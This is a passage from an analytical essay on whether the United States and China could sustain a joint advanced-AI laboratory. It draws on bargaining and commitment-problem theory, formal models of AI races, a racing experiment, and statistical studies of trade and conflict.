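The partners can delay defection by making their contributions useless apart. Schelling mentions criminals who tear a treasure map in half, or who give one partner the gun and the other the ammunition. In a joint laboratory, each country might supply a part of the training system that does not work without the other's. This would reduce the gain from leaving, at least until one side learned to make the missing part.

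### Shifts in power

Even two states that understand each other perfectly and have no wish to fight may be unable to keep an agreement if one is getting stronger. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 and fighting costs each of them 10. One has a 60% chance of winning today, so it can expect 50 from a war. Next year its chance will fall to 20%, and its rival will then have no reason to offer more than 10. The rival could promise better terms now, but would have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state therefore does better to fight unless its rival can hand over at least 40 immediately.

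Fearon thinks this kind of fear made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. They expected Russia to become stronger, and Russia could not credibly promise to use its strength with restraint in the Balkans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems like this contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

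Supporters of a joint laboratory can use this argument, since a laboratory that keeps both countries level would prevent the shift in power they fear. But sharing can also cause a shift. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to put more pressure on them. Model weights and inference compute are like strategic territory because a state that receives them can bargain harder next time. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems Fearon describes, including pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory.

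An equal split of compute between the United States and China would remove the danger of a future American lead by making China much stronger at the start. The United States might accept this if it expected China to catch up soon anyway. Otherwise it would see the agreement as giving up its advantage.

A gradual shift can also undermine a project that begins well. Suppose a lagging partner would gain 40 by leaving in the first year, and each year of joint work adds 10 to that gain. At a 95% chance of survival, its expected loss from leaving is 76, so it leaves in the fifth year, when the gain reaches 80. Its partner can make the same calculation and may want to leave in the fourth year, before it gives away any more. If the lagging state anticipates that, it has a reason to leave in the third.

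Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals make compensating gains. Partners in a joint AI project could similarly adjust their shares of compute as their abilities changed, if they could agree on how much each had learned.

### Repeated play, small steps and equal stakes

The usual answer to these problems is that two states that expect to keep dealing with each other won't sacrifice years of cooperation for one gain. This is a good argument if the project is stable, but repetition also makes the project's future value more sensitive to doubts about its survival. Suppose the project pays a state 10 a year for as long as it lasts. The state can expect 190 in all if the project has a 95% chance of surviving each year, but only about 4 if the chance is 30%. The same fall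 in confidence cut the expected loss in the first example by about two-thirds, but here it cuts the project's future value by nearly 98%.

Repeated dealings cannot prevent defection if a single defection can leave the other side unable to respond. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back but would prefer peace to an open gunfight. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can rely on punishing the other later, because he may already be dead. This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib, because if a lead in AI does bring the dominance they fear, the prospect of future cooperation will do little to restrain a state that is close to it. Repeated dealings should work better if the military advantage comes gradually, but the two countries would then have the least need for a joint laboratory.

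Schelling also recommends dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives as much, each may fear that the other will cheat. They can instead take turns giving small amounts, so that neither ever risks more than one contribution. Two governments could build a shared data centre in this way, adding a few chips at a time. Unlike the donations, the chips accumulate, and by the hundredth delivery the host could seize all of them. Small steps therefore reduce the risk much more at the start of the project than at the end. Model weights are even harder to hand over gradually, because a partial file is of little use until the last pieces complete the model.

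Small steps are probably more useful for penalties. Schelling observes that a donor's threat to end all foreign aid may be hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt both countries, whereas a threat to cut aid slightly for each misuse of funds is believable. A joint project could reduce a violator's computing time by a few per cent instead of expelling it. This would avoid some of the difficulty with Plan A, where the punishment is so destructive that the victim might not carry it out. But a defector can also take small steps, keeping each violation too small to provoke a response from its partner.

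Equal stakes deter defection less than they seem to. If each state keeps chips worth 20 on the other's territory and both seize what they hold, each loses 20 and gains 20. But a state that withdraws its own chips first and then seizes its partner's ends up with both, so each has a reason to move first. Fearon shows how this kind of advantage can rule out a peaceful settlement in the military case. If attacking first gives a state a 60% chance of winning and waiting gives it only 40%, no peaceful agreement is self-enforcing unless the two sides' combined costs of war exceed a fifth of what is at stake. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause wars by themselves, and thinks they usually make other disputes harder to settle. Still, equal stakes offer no protection if both governments lose confidence at the same time.

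Reducing what either side could gain by defecting is more promising. Schelling gives the example of two wary partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they cannot do business without it. In the first example, cutting the gain from defecting from 40 to 8 would keep the state in the project even if it thought the chance of survival was only 10%. Chips that needed both governments' permission to run might have a similar effect inside a shared data centre, but either country could still use a secret data centre to apply what its researchers had learned.

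## Models and experiments on AI races

The theory of hostages concerns states that have already joined a project. Researchers who model AI races study rivals who build AI separately, and work out how much of their haste comes from the rewards of finishing first. A joint project that shared those rewards might remove that reason to race. Few of these researchers consider joint development directly, so their results need some adapting to apply to it.

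Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take over safety. Taking more care slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. "Enmity" is how much a team minds losing to another, and it ranges from zero, where the team is equally happy with any safe winner, to full, where it dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster. More enmity or more teams can increase the danger.

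Information about rivals also increases the danger, because a team that can see one close behind knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call this an information hazard in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. This seems to weaken the case for a joint laboratory, whose supporters want each government to see what the other is building, though in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can respond when it sees another being reckless.

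### When holding back pays

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs that supporters of the US racing to AGI seem to assume. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival races. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

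They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because hurried development makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, who might steal the model weights or sabotage the leading project. They conclude that, with these values, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is true only in a narrow sense. With the new payoffs, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. It never does worse by racing, so the slightest doubt about the rival would be enough to make it race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice is not fixed, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They also warn that only the order of the payoffs means much.

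A joint project could change the payoffs further. If both states received each new model, racing alone would be worth less than 3, and each state would have a positive reason to hold back as long as it trusted the other. A state whose partner broke away would also keep its copy of the latest shared model. If its payoff were then more than 1, it would do better to hold back even against a rival that raced.

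Roussel and colleagues make a similar argument with a fuller model. Two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and a moratorium, which carries none. A moratorium in their equations does not end the contest, because one state still gets superintelligence first, but safely. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. W is the winner's advantage. It is 0 if the loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the loser gets nothing. A state's expected payoff is

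P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s is the chance that its own victory would be safe and s′ is the same for its rival. Both are 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 in a race.

Racing against a rival that holds back improves a state's chance of winning. For two equally capable states, and with little uncertainty about the technology, it goes up from 50% to 82%. Their formulas then give the cost of catastrophe above which a state holds back:

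| Winner's advantage (W) | Holds back if its rival does | Holds back even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.4 | C above 0.04 | C above 2.9 |
| 0 | Always | Always |

Suppose the winner takes everything and both governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Each would keep to a moratorium if it expected the other to, but would race if it expected the other to race, which is the stag hunt again. If the loser does as well as the winner, neither has any reason to race. The table also suggests that even partial sharing helps, since a government needs to fear catastrophe much less to hold back at 0.4 than at 1.

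The state that is behind is harder to restrain. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning an even contest, and the winner takes everything. The leader holds back, even on its own, once C is above 1.4, but the laggard joins a moratorium only if C is above 3.6, so between those values only the laggard races. If the states shared most of the prize, with W at 0.4, the laggard would hold back alongside the leader once C was above 0.8.

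Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about C, because none of it shows how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by its main rival. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

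### Rivals who can change speed

In practice, a government can speed up or slow down many times before anyone builds superintelligence. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety measures can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

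A firm's profit grows at the rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at the lower rate β as its rival's does. If both firms "pace", they advance exactly as fast as safety does and run no risk. λ is a single number for the danger of racing. There are three cases:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and pacing cannot last;
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last;
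- if λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and endless racing cannot.

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. When both firms race, each gains α from its own progress and loses β from its rival's, so both are better off racing below the lower limit. Between the limits, both would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with the 0.3448 it would get by continuing to race.

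The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot pool anything, but its limits on λ show what a joint project might change. A single owner choosing between racing and pacing would pace whenever λ was above the lower limit. A joint project could therefore prevent a race that might otherwise persist when λ was between the lower and upper limits. Below the lower limit, a joint project would also race, since its members would still want the benefits of AI sooner. In this model, a joint laboratory would be more cautious, as Goldstein and Salib expect, only if its members considered racing dangerous enough.

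Joint safety research would help in another way. If it raised g from 0.5 to 0.9, with α at 2 and β at 1, the limits would drop from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Rivals would then slow down for much smaller dangers, and they would not have to share a frontier model.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider secret work, where a firm can develop an AI model for a fixed period before deploying it and its rival sees nothing until then. Each firm promises to pace for as long as the other does, and to race forever once it catches the other racing. A firm that cheats can use the secret period to build a lead that its rival never closes. The table gives the longest secret period at which pacing still lasts if the danger is constant, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. The periods are in the model's own units, not months or years.

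| Danger of racing (λ) | Longest secret period |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None, because the firms race even without secrecy |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. If racing is dangerous enough, a firm would not want to race even if nobody could see it. But at a danger level of 0.6, pacing works only if racing is detected very quickly.

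Openness makes rivals safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model but more reckless in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. A joint laboratory's openness should therefore reassure its members only if each could speed up again, or impose some other penalty, soon after catching the other cheating.

The model probably understates the problem of a covert parallel project because it assumes that a hidden AI system brings its owner no benefit until deployment, which reveals the system. A government could secretly use such a system to plan a military campaign or find weaknesses in a rival's computers.

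### Sharing the prize and sharing the research

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to modelling a joint project. Three laboratories go through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, so a slower laboratory reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Each laboratory's payoff is

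e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first term is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where H is the total hazard from all three laboratories. T is the number of months the laboratory takes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is what the laboratory is worth whoever wins, Π is a prize for commercial leadership, and p is the laboratory's chance of winning it, which rises if the laboratory finishes early.

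Gan calculates how much safer another month's delay must make the world before a laboratory will accept it. A racing laboratory requires H to fall by at least 0.083, partly because it would lose ground in the contest and partly because it bears only a third of the danger it creates. If one rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, the laboratories as a group accept the delay for a fall of 0.0025, because delaying them all leaves each one's chance of winning unchanged.

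| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race, and the prize is half of the industry's value | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but the prize is only a quarter of the value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One research share binds every laboratory | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

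The common research share resembles a treaty on the speed of development, since the laboratories stay separate and share nothing. The case in which the prize does not depend on speed is more like Bostrom's scheme for rivals to invest in the leading company, at least if they owned enough of it not to care who won.

A joint laboratory has more in common with the case Gan calls open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The laboratories then advance together and no longer compete to get ahead. Each laboratory's research also brings everyone's arrival forward and endangers everyone in the same proportion, so a laboratory no longer gets the whole benefit of its own speed while bearing only a third of the danger. In Gan's calculation, the laboratories slow down as much as they would under the common rule, even though nobody sets their speed.

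This supports Goldstein and Salib's idea of keeping both countries level, but the condition is hard to meet. A laboratory that publishes late gets a head start, and one that keeps some research private again has a reason to hurry. The risk also stays high when only one of the three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace. The other two still spend 35% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. A joint laboratory might face a similar problem if it left out a strong competitor.

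The figures themselves deserve little weight. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the contest's sensitivity to speed so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. That choice partly builds in the conclusion that the contest causes most of the haste. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory already bore the full danger of its own research, removing it would close only the last 39%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the 91% and 39% drop to 69% and 20%.

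The model also leaves out most reasons for wanting AI soon. The laboratories earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, and the payoff excludes cures and economic growth for the public. This helps explain why the best common research share is close to zero. Governments would be unlikely to wait 69 months for technology they could have in 18. If they accepted a delay of at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

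### An experiment with paired players

There is much less evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and analysed the decisions of 338. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African. Each person played a company competing against one other company.

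In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and proportionally lower for those who had chosen it less often.

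Players facing a 90% risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, with a standardised difference of only 0.03. The group facing a 10% risk, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of 0.32 to 0.34. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

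The opponent's previous move seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, which fits the fear that recklessness spreads between rivals. However, the researchers looked for this pattern after their main predictions had failed, and the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance in the type of regression they had planned in advance.

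The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. In the fullest regression, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, a larger lead went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe.

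In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would tie, split the prize and get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 103 points, even in the 60% group. In joint development, a promise to share only if nobody pulls ahead would therefore reward a very small lead. It would be safer to split the prize equally whatever the final positions, but somebody would have to enforce this.

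Fernández Domingos and Han did not let players agree on such a split, pool their progress or hide their moves. A setback also harmed only one player, unlike an AI catastrophe that harms both countries. The stakes were £2 rather than national survival, so the experiment is at most weak evidence that rivals copy each other's recklessness.

### When a partner can cheat or leave

Most of the findings in favour of sharing assume that the sharing will happen. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the winner cannot refuse to give the loser its share. Gan's common rule binds every laboratory, and open source works only if they all publish everything. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm abandon pacing, openly or in secret, but the firms have no shared results to take with them.

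Cheating can become more tempting as an arrangement succeeds. At the slow pace of Gan's common rule, going slightly faster adds little danger. A laboratory that secretly finished a month early would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75%, while the extra danger would reduce it by less than 0.1%. With only two laboratories, a secret head start of a year would raise the cheat's chance of winning from 50% to about 71%. Gan acknowledges that a secret advance would still benefit a laboratory when all the others comply.

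A promise to share can help even if governments only half believe it. Suppose each government promises the other an equal outcome if it wins, and the loser would otherwise get nothing. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other would keep the promise, the winner's expected advantage falls from 1 to 0.4. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this is enough to make a mutual moratorium stable for nearly any government that considers a catastrophe worse than total defeat. However, the governments must remain this confident until one of them wins, which is when breaking the promise brings the greatest gain.

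None of these researchers models a partner that leaves with the project's results, but the payoffs from Roussel and colleagues can be used to estimate the outcome roughly. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning an even contest, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1). Without a joint project, both states race, and the expected payoff is 0.60 for the leader and −0.05 for the laggard. A joint project that lasted, shared everything and avoided catastrophe would give each state 1. If the project made the two states equally capable and then broke up, they would race, and each could expect about 0.28.

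The laggard gains either way, so it should join even if it expects the project to fail. The leader should join only if it thinks the project has at least a 45% chance of lasting. It would need less confidence if it kept part of its lead after a break-up, for example by sharing the weights but holding on to most of the chips. If it still had a 73% chance of winning the race that followed, the project would need only a 24% chance of lasting.

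## Theories and statistical studies of trade and war

No two rival powers have yet built advanced AI together, so there is no record of whether doing so would restrain them. But many rivals have traded with each other, and scholars have argued for over a century about whether trade kept them from fighting. They also disagree about how it might do so, which matters here because an AI project run by two governments could restrain a state in only some of the ways that trade could.

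### How trade might keep the peace

The oldest argument is that war destroys trade, so states that trade more have more to lose. Norman Angell, a British journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that a modern country's wealth lay largely in credit and contracts, which a conqueror would ruin by invading, so even the victor would not profit. Angell had called such a war futile, not impossible, so the First World War did not refute him, though readers often think it did. His argument can restrain only a government that accepts it and values prosperity above whatever it would be fighting for.

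*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) turns this argument into a formal model. Two countries try to negotiate over a dispute, but each knows more than the other about how well it would do in a war. Each is tempted to exaggerate its strength to win concessions, so talks sometimes fail even though both countries would be better off with a deal. The more the two would lose by fighting, the less often talks fail. Trade with the rest of the world reduces a country's loss if it can buy the same goods there as it buys from its opponent.

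Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, doubts that making war more expensive for both sides is enough to prevent it, because each may demand more, expecting the other to give way. He thinks economic ties help mainly by letting governments show their resolve without using force. A government that says it would fight over an island may be bluffing. If it suspends profitable trade, or keeps up its threats while foreign investors withdraw their money, its rival learns that it really cares about the island. The two can then reach a settlement that reflects how much each wants the island, without first going to war.

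Trade may also change who within a country wants peace. Exporters and investors have a reason to lobby against a conflict that would lose them customers, while companies that compete with imports may have less reason to. Lobbying does not always work when a government thinks its security is at stake. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, several large American chipmakers earned more revenue in China than at home. The industry's main association warned publicly that export controls could harm the industry, but the controls continued.

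### How dependence might cause a war

Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist of international politics, thought that dependence made states insecure. He argued that because no world government protects a state's supplies, a state that needs foreign goods will try either to control their source or to need them less. He also argued that closer contact gives countries more to quarrel about, and he thought it an advantage of the Cold War that the United States and the Soviet Union depended so little on each other. Some mathematical models also cast doubt on the idea that trade promotes peace. *Globalization and Peace* (Schneider and Barbieri, 1999) found that the most recent formal models of the time predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, and that one important model predicted it would make conflict worse.

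Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade can make war either less or more likely, depending on whether a state expects its trade to continue. A dependent state wants peace when its prospects are good, but if it expects to lose its supplies, it has a reason to fight before it weakens. Losing trade can leave a country worse off than if it had never traded, because its industries have come to rely on the imports.

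For example, trade might be worth 10 to a state, and losing it might cost the state 30. If t is the chance that the trade will continue, the state can expect

10t − 30(1 − t).

The expected value of trading is 8 if the trade has a 95% chance of continuing, 0 if the chance is 75%, and −14 if it is 40%. A war that secured the same supplies with a net value of −12 would be worse than peace at 75% but better at 40%.

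Copeland applies this to Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the American government froze Japan's assets, and officials enforced the freeze so strictly that the oil sales stopped. Japanese planners expected their reserves to run out within about two years. In December, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies without interference. Japan had depended on American oil for years, but by then its leaders no longer expected to be able to buy more.

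Critics can reply that the United States cut off the oil because Japan was conquering its neighbours. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, when it could still buy American oil, and many of its officers had wanted a self-sufficient empire since the First World War. Copeland uses Japan's poor trade prospects to explain its expansion, but the expansion was therefore partly the cause of those prospects. He can answer that tariffs had already closed other markets to Japan during the Depression, and that the embargo explains why Japan attacked a much stronger opponent when it did. Both accounts fit the events fairly well, and it is hard to choose between them because historians have to infer leaders' expectations partly from their actions.

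Under Copeland's theory, a state that lost confidence in a joint AI project might have a reason to attack rather than just leave, especially if it had closed its own frontier laboratory when it joined and would fall far behind once its partner cut it off.

### Control of a network's central points

How much two countries trade can be a poor guide to what one can do to the other. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), point out that many global networks have a few hubs that handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch the traffic (which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect") or cut off a rival (the "chokepoint effect").

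Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil. Iran hardly traded with the United States at the time, so a measure of trade between the two would have shown almost no dependence. American restrictions on advanced chips and Chinese restrictions on rare earths also rely on control of points in a supply chain that others cannot easily avoid.

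A shared data centre would be this kind of hub. Whoever ran it could stop the partner's work and might be able to read the partner's questions to the models, which could reveal much about its military plans. Joint control would reduce the danger if neither government could read the other's work or shut it down alone. However, countries outside the project that came to rely on its models would be vulnerable to both owners of the hub.

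Using a chokepoint can also weaken it, because other countries see what happened and start to build alternatives, as China and Russia have done with payment systems. A government that used a joint project to pressure its partner might therefore succeed once but lose its leverage afterwards.

### Studies with opposite results

In most statistical studies, each observation is a pair of states in a single year, such as France and Germany in 1960. The outcome measured is usually a "militarised interstate dispute", in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. Very few of these disputes become wars.

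*The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett 1997), an influential study of 1950–85, found that pairs of states that traded more had fewer disputes, after allowing for democracy, alliances, economic growth and other influences. It measured each state's dependence as its trade with the other divided by its GDP. The lower figure is especially important, on the theory that the less dependent state is freer to start a fight. *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett 1999) extended the analysis to 1885–1992 and again found a strong and statistically significant effect.

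Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found almost the opposite for 1870–1938. Low to moderate trade dependence went with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence went with more, whether or not the two states depended on each other equally. She found no effect on wars. Her data cover 14,341 pair-years, with 270 disputes and 14 wars.

The period alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the second study by Oneal and Russett covers most of Barbieri's years. The studies also measure dependence differently. Oneal and Russett compared trade with a partner to the country's GDP, while Barbieri started from the partner's share of the country's total foreign trade. If a country's foreign trade equals 10% of its GDP and 60% of that trade is with one neighbour, trade with the neighbour equals 6% of its GDP. If a second country's foreign trade equals its whole GDP and 10% of it is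 with the same neighbour, the figure is 10%. By Oneal and Russett's measure, the second country is more dependent, but by a measure based on shares of trade, the first is six times as dependent. Neither measure accounts for how hard it would be to replace the goods.

Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) adds a measure of financial openness based on the number of government restrictions on capital movements. It finds that open financial markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests are each associated with fewer disputes, and that together they account for the peace usually credited to democracy. This fits Gartzke's view that investors help governments send believable signals. But Allan Dafoe showed in 2011 that the result for democracy depended partly on leaving out the years before 1966 and some communist countries. His criticism does not rule out a financial effect,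 but data that omit these cases are a weak basis for predicting relations between the United States and a communist rival.

Results also depend on which pairs of states researchers count. Bolivia and Nepal, for example, barely trade and have no practical way to fight. Including thousands of such pairs can hide a peaceful effect of trade among states that might go to war. Oneal and Russett therefore concentrated on "politically relevant" pairs, meaning neighbours and any pair that includes a major power. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Oneal and Russett 1999) repeated their critics' tests on data for 1950–92 and found that trade had no effect across all pairs but a peaceful one among politically relevant pairs. The United States and China are a politically relevant pair, so the second result is more relevant here, though many pairs in that group have little else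 in common with them.

The rarity of war makes these findings less certain. Barbieri's 14 wars are about one per 1,000 observations. Reclassifying a few could change the result, and a single large conflict such as the First World War can produce several warring pairs. Martin and colleagues lost about 80,000 of their 223,788 observations when they restricted one test to full wars, because some years had none. Barbieri's failure to find an effect on wars is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Disputes provide more data, but trade could easily prevent minor naval confrontations without preventing a war over national survival, or the reverse.

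### Does trade bring peace, or peace bring trade?

Countries that trade a lot might fight less because fighting, or the fear of it, reduces trade. Martin and colleagues found that a military dispute reduced trade between the two countries by more than 35% from its expected level, and that trade took about 17 years to recover. In some of their estimates, trade was already unusually low for three years before the dispute. A study that only compared trade with conflict would find less conflict between countries that traded more, even if trade did nothing to prevent it.

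Researchers can separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade by estimating two equations together, one for each effect. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny did this in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. *Trade and Conflict* (Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins, 2010) tried different measures of distance, ways of filling gaps in the trade data and definitions of conflict. It found consistently strong evidence that conflict reduces trade, but "weak and inconsistent" evidence that trade reduces conflict. Some changes in the data and assumptions produced results that favoured quite different theories.

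Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, reanalysed the 2004 data and objected that the conflict equation had left out distance. Hegre (2009), in *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?*, points out that the "gravity model", which predicts more trade between large economies that are close together, also predicts military disputes well. Large neighbours trade more and have more to fight about. A study that ignores size and distance may conclude that trade has no effect, because the extra disputes between large neighbours offset any restraint from their trade. When Hegre and colleagues added the missing factors, they again found that trade reduced conflict.

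They also argue that trade must make conflict less likely if violence damages commerce, since leaders would otherwise be acting irrationally. This goes too far, because a government may know exactly how much trade it would lose and still consider the disputed territory worth more. Gartzke argues that if both sides expect to lose trade, each may also hold out in the hope that the other will give way. Their statistical objection is more persuasive, though a result that depends this much on how researchers treat size and distance is little guide to how far a particular project would restrain its members.

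### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues provide the most useful estimates for assessing joint AI development because they separate trade between two countries from each country's trade with the rest of the world. Their data cover 1950–2000, and they measure trade four years before the outcome to reduce bias from reverse causation. They count displays of force, uses of force and wars as conflict, but not threats. More trade between two countries is associated with less conflict between them, while more trade with the rest of the world is associated with more.

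To judge the size of these effects, they calculated what would have happened in 2000 between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart if trade had returned to its 1970 level.

| Trade levels | Average yearly chance of a military conflict |
|---|---|
| As they were in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries returns to its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world returns to its 1970 level | 3.41% |
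| Both return to their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

For the median pair in this group, trade between the two countries rose by 154% relative to GDP over those 30 years. On these estimates, this growth reduced their chance of conflict by only about 7%, while growth in their trade with the rest of the world raised it by about 31%, so globalisation as a whole made nearby countries more likely to fight.

The benefit of trade between the two countries is also less certain than the table suggests, because it is significant only at the 10% level in the regression behind these figures. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries with itself at other times, the benefit was no longer significant. They attribute this to errors in the trade figures of countries that fight each other, and report that further tests, using outside influences on trade, supported their theory. They may be right,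 but advocates of joint AI development most need the comparison over time, since they claim that the same two rivals would behave better with closer ties.

Distance is another reason for caution, because the effects are extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and Washington is about 11,000 kilometres from Beijing. Martin and colleagues use distance partly because nearby countries are more likely to have disputes about borders or minorities. The United States and China have a serious dispute over Taiwan despite the distance, so the estimate for distant pairs may understate trade's effect on them. There are too few pairs of distant nuclear powers to estimate the effect separately.

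Lee and Pyun, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), analysed 243,225 observations from the same half-century. Like Martin and colleagues, they found that trade between two countries promotes peace, especially between neighbours. Unlike Martin and colleagues, they found that global openness also promotes peace, especially between countries far apart. Together, the two studies give more support to ties between rivals than to the idea that reducing other trade would make those ties more effective.

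### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's trade with Ukraine fell sharply between its annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion in 2022. The invasion is therefore weak evidence about two countries whose trade with each other is still thriving, though it seemed to many people to discredit the commercial peace because Russia went to war despite its large gas sales to Europe. *Conflict and Intergroup Trade* (Korovkin and Makarin, 2023) examines Ukrainian firms before and after the conflict began in 2014. Firms in districts with fewer ethnic Russians cut their trade with Russia more, even away from the fighting. Korovkin and Makarin attribute this to a loss of trust between Ukrainians and Russians, and their findings add to the evidence that conflict reduces trade.

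Russia's trade with Europe could have restrained it only if Russian leaders expected Europe to give up that trade if Russia invaded Ukraine. They had some reason to doubt this, because most of the trade had continued after Russia annexed Crimea. Similarly, a joint AI project would discourage a Chinese attack on Taiwan only if China believed that the United States would end the project in response, even though the United States would lose its own share too.

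Some economists have since applied the theory to "de-risking", in which governments reduce their dependence on rivals. Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig argue in *The Fragmentation Paradox* that a country that prepares for war in this way also reduces the economic loss that discourages war. Copeland's theory suggests another danger, that the rival may see the preparations as a sign that its trade will soon end. De-risking may still be sensible if a government thinks that war is likely anyway, or that its rival would use the dependence to threaten it.

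### From trade to a single AI project

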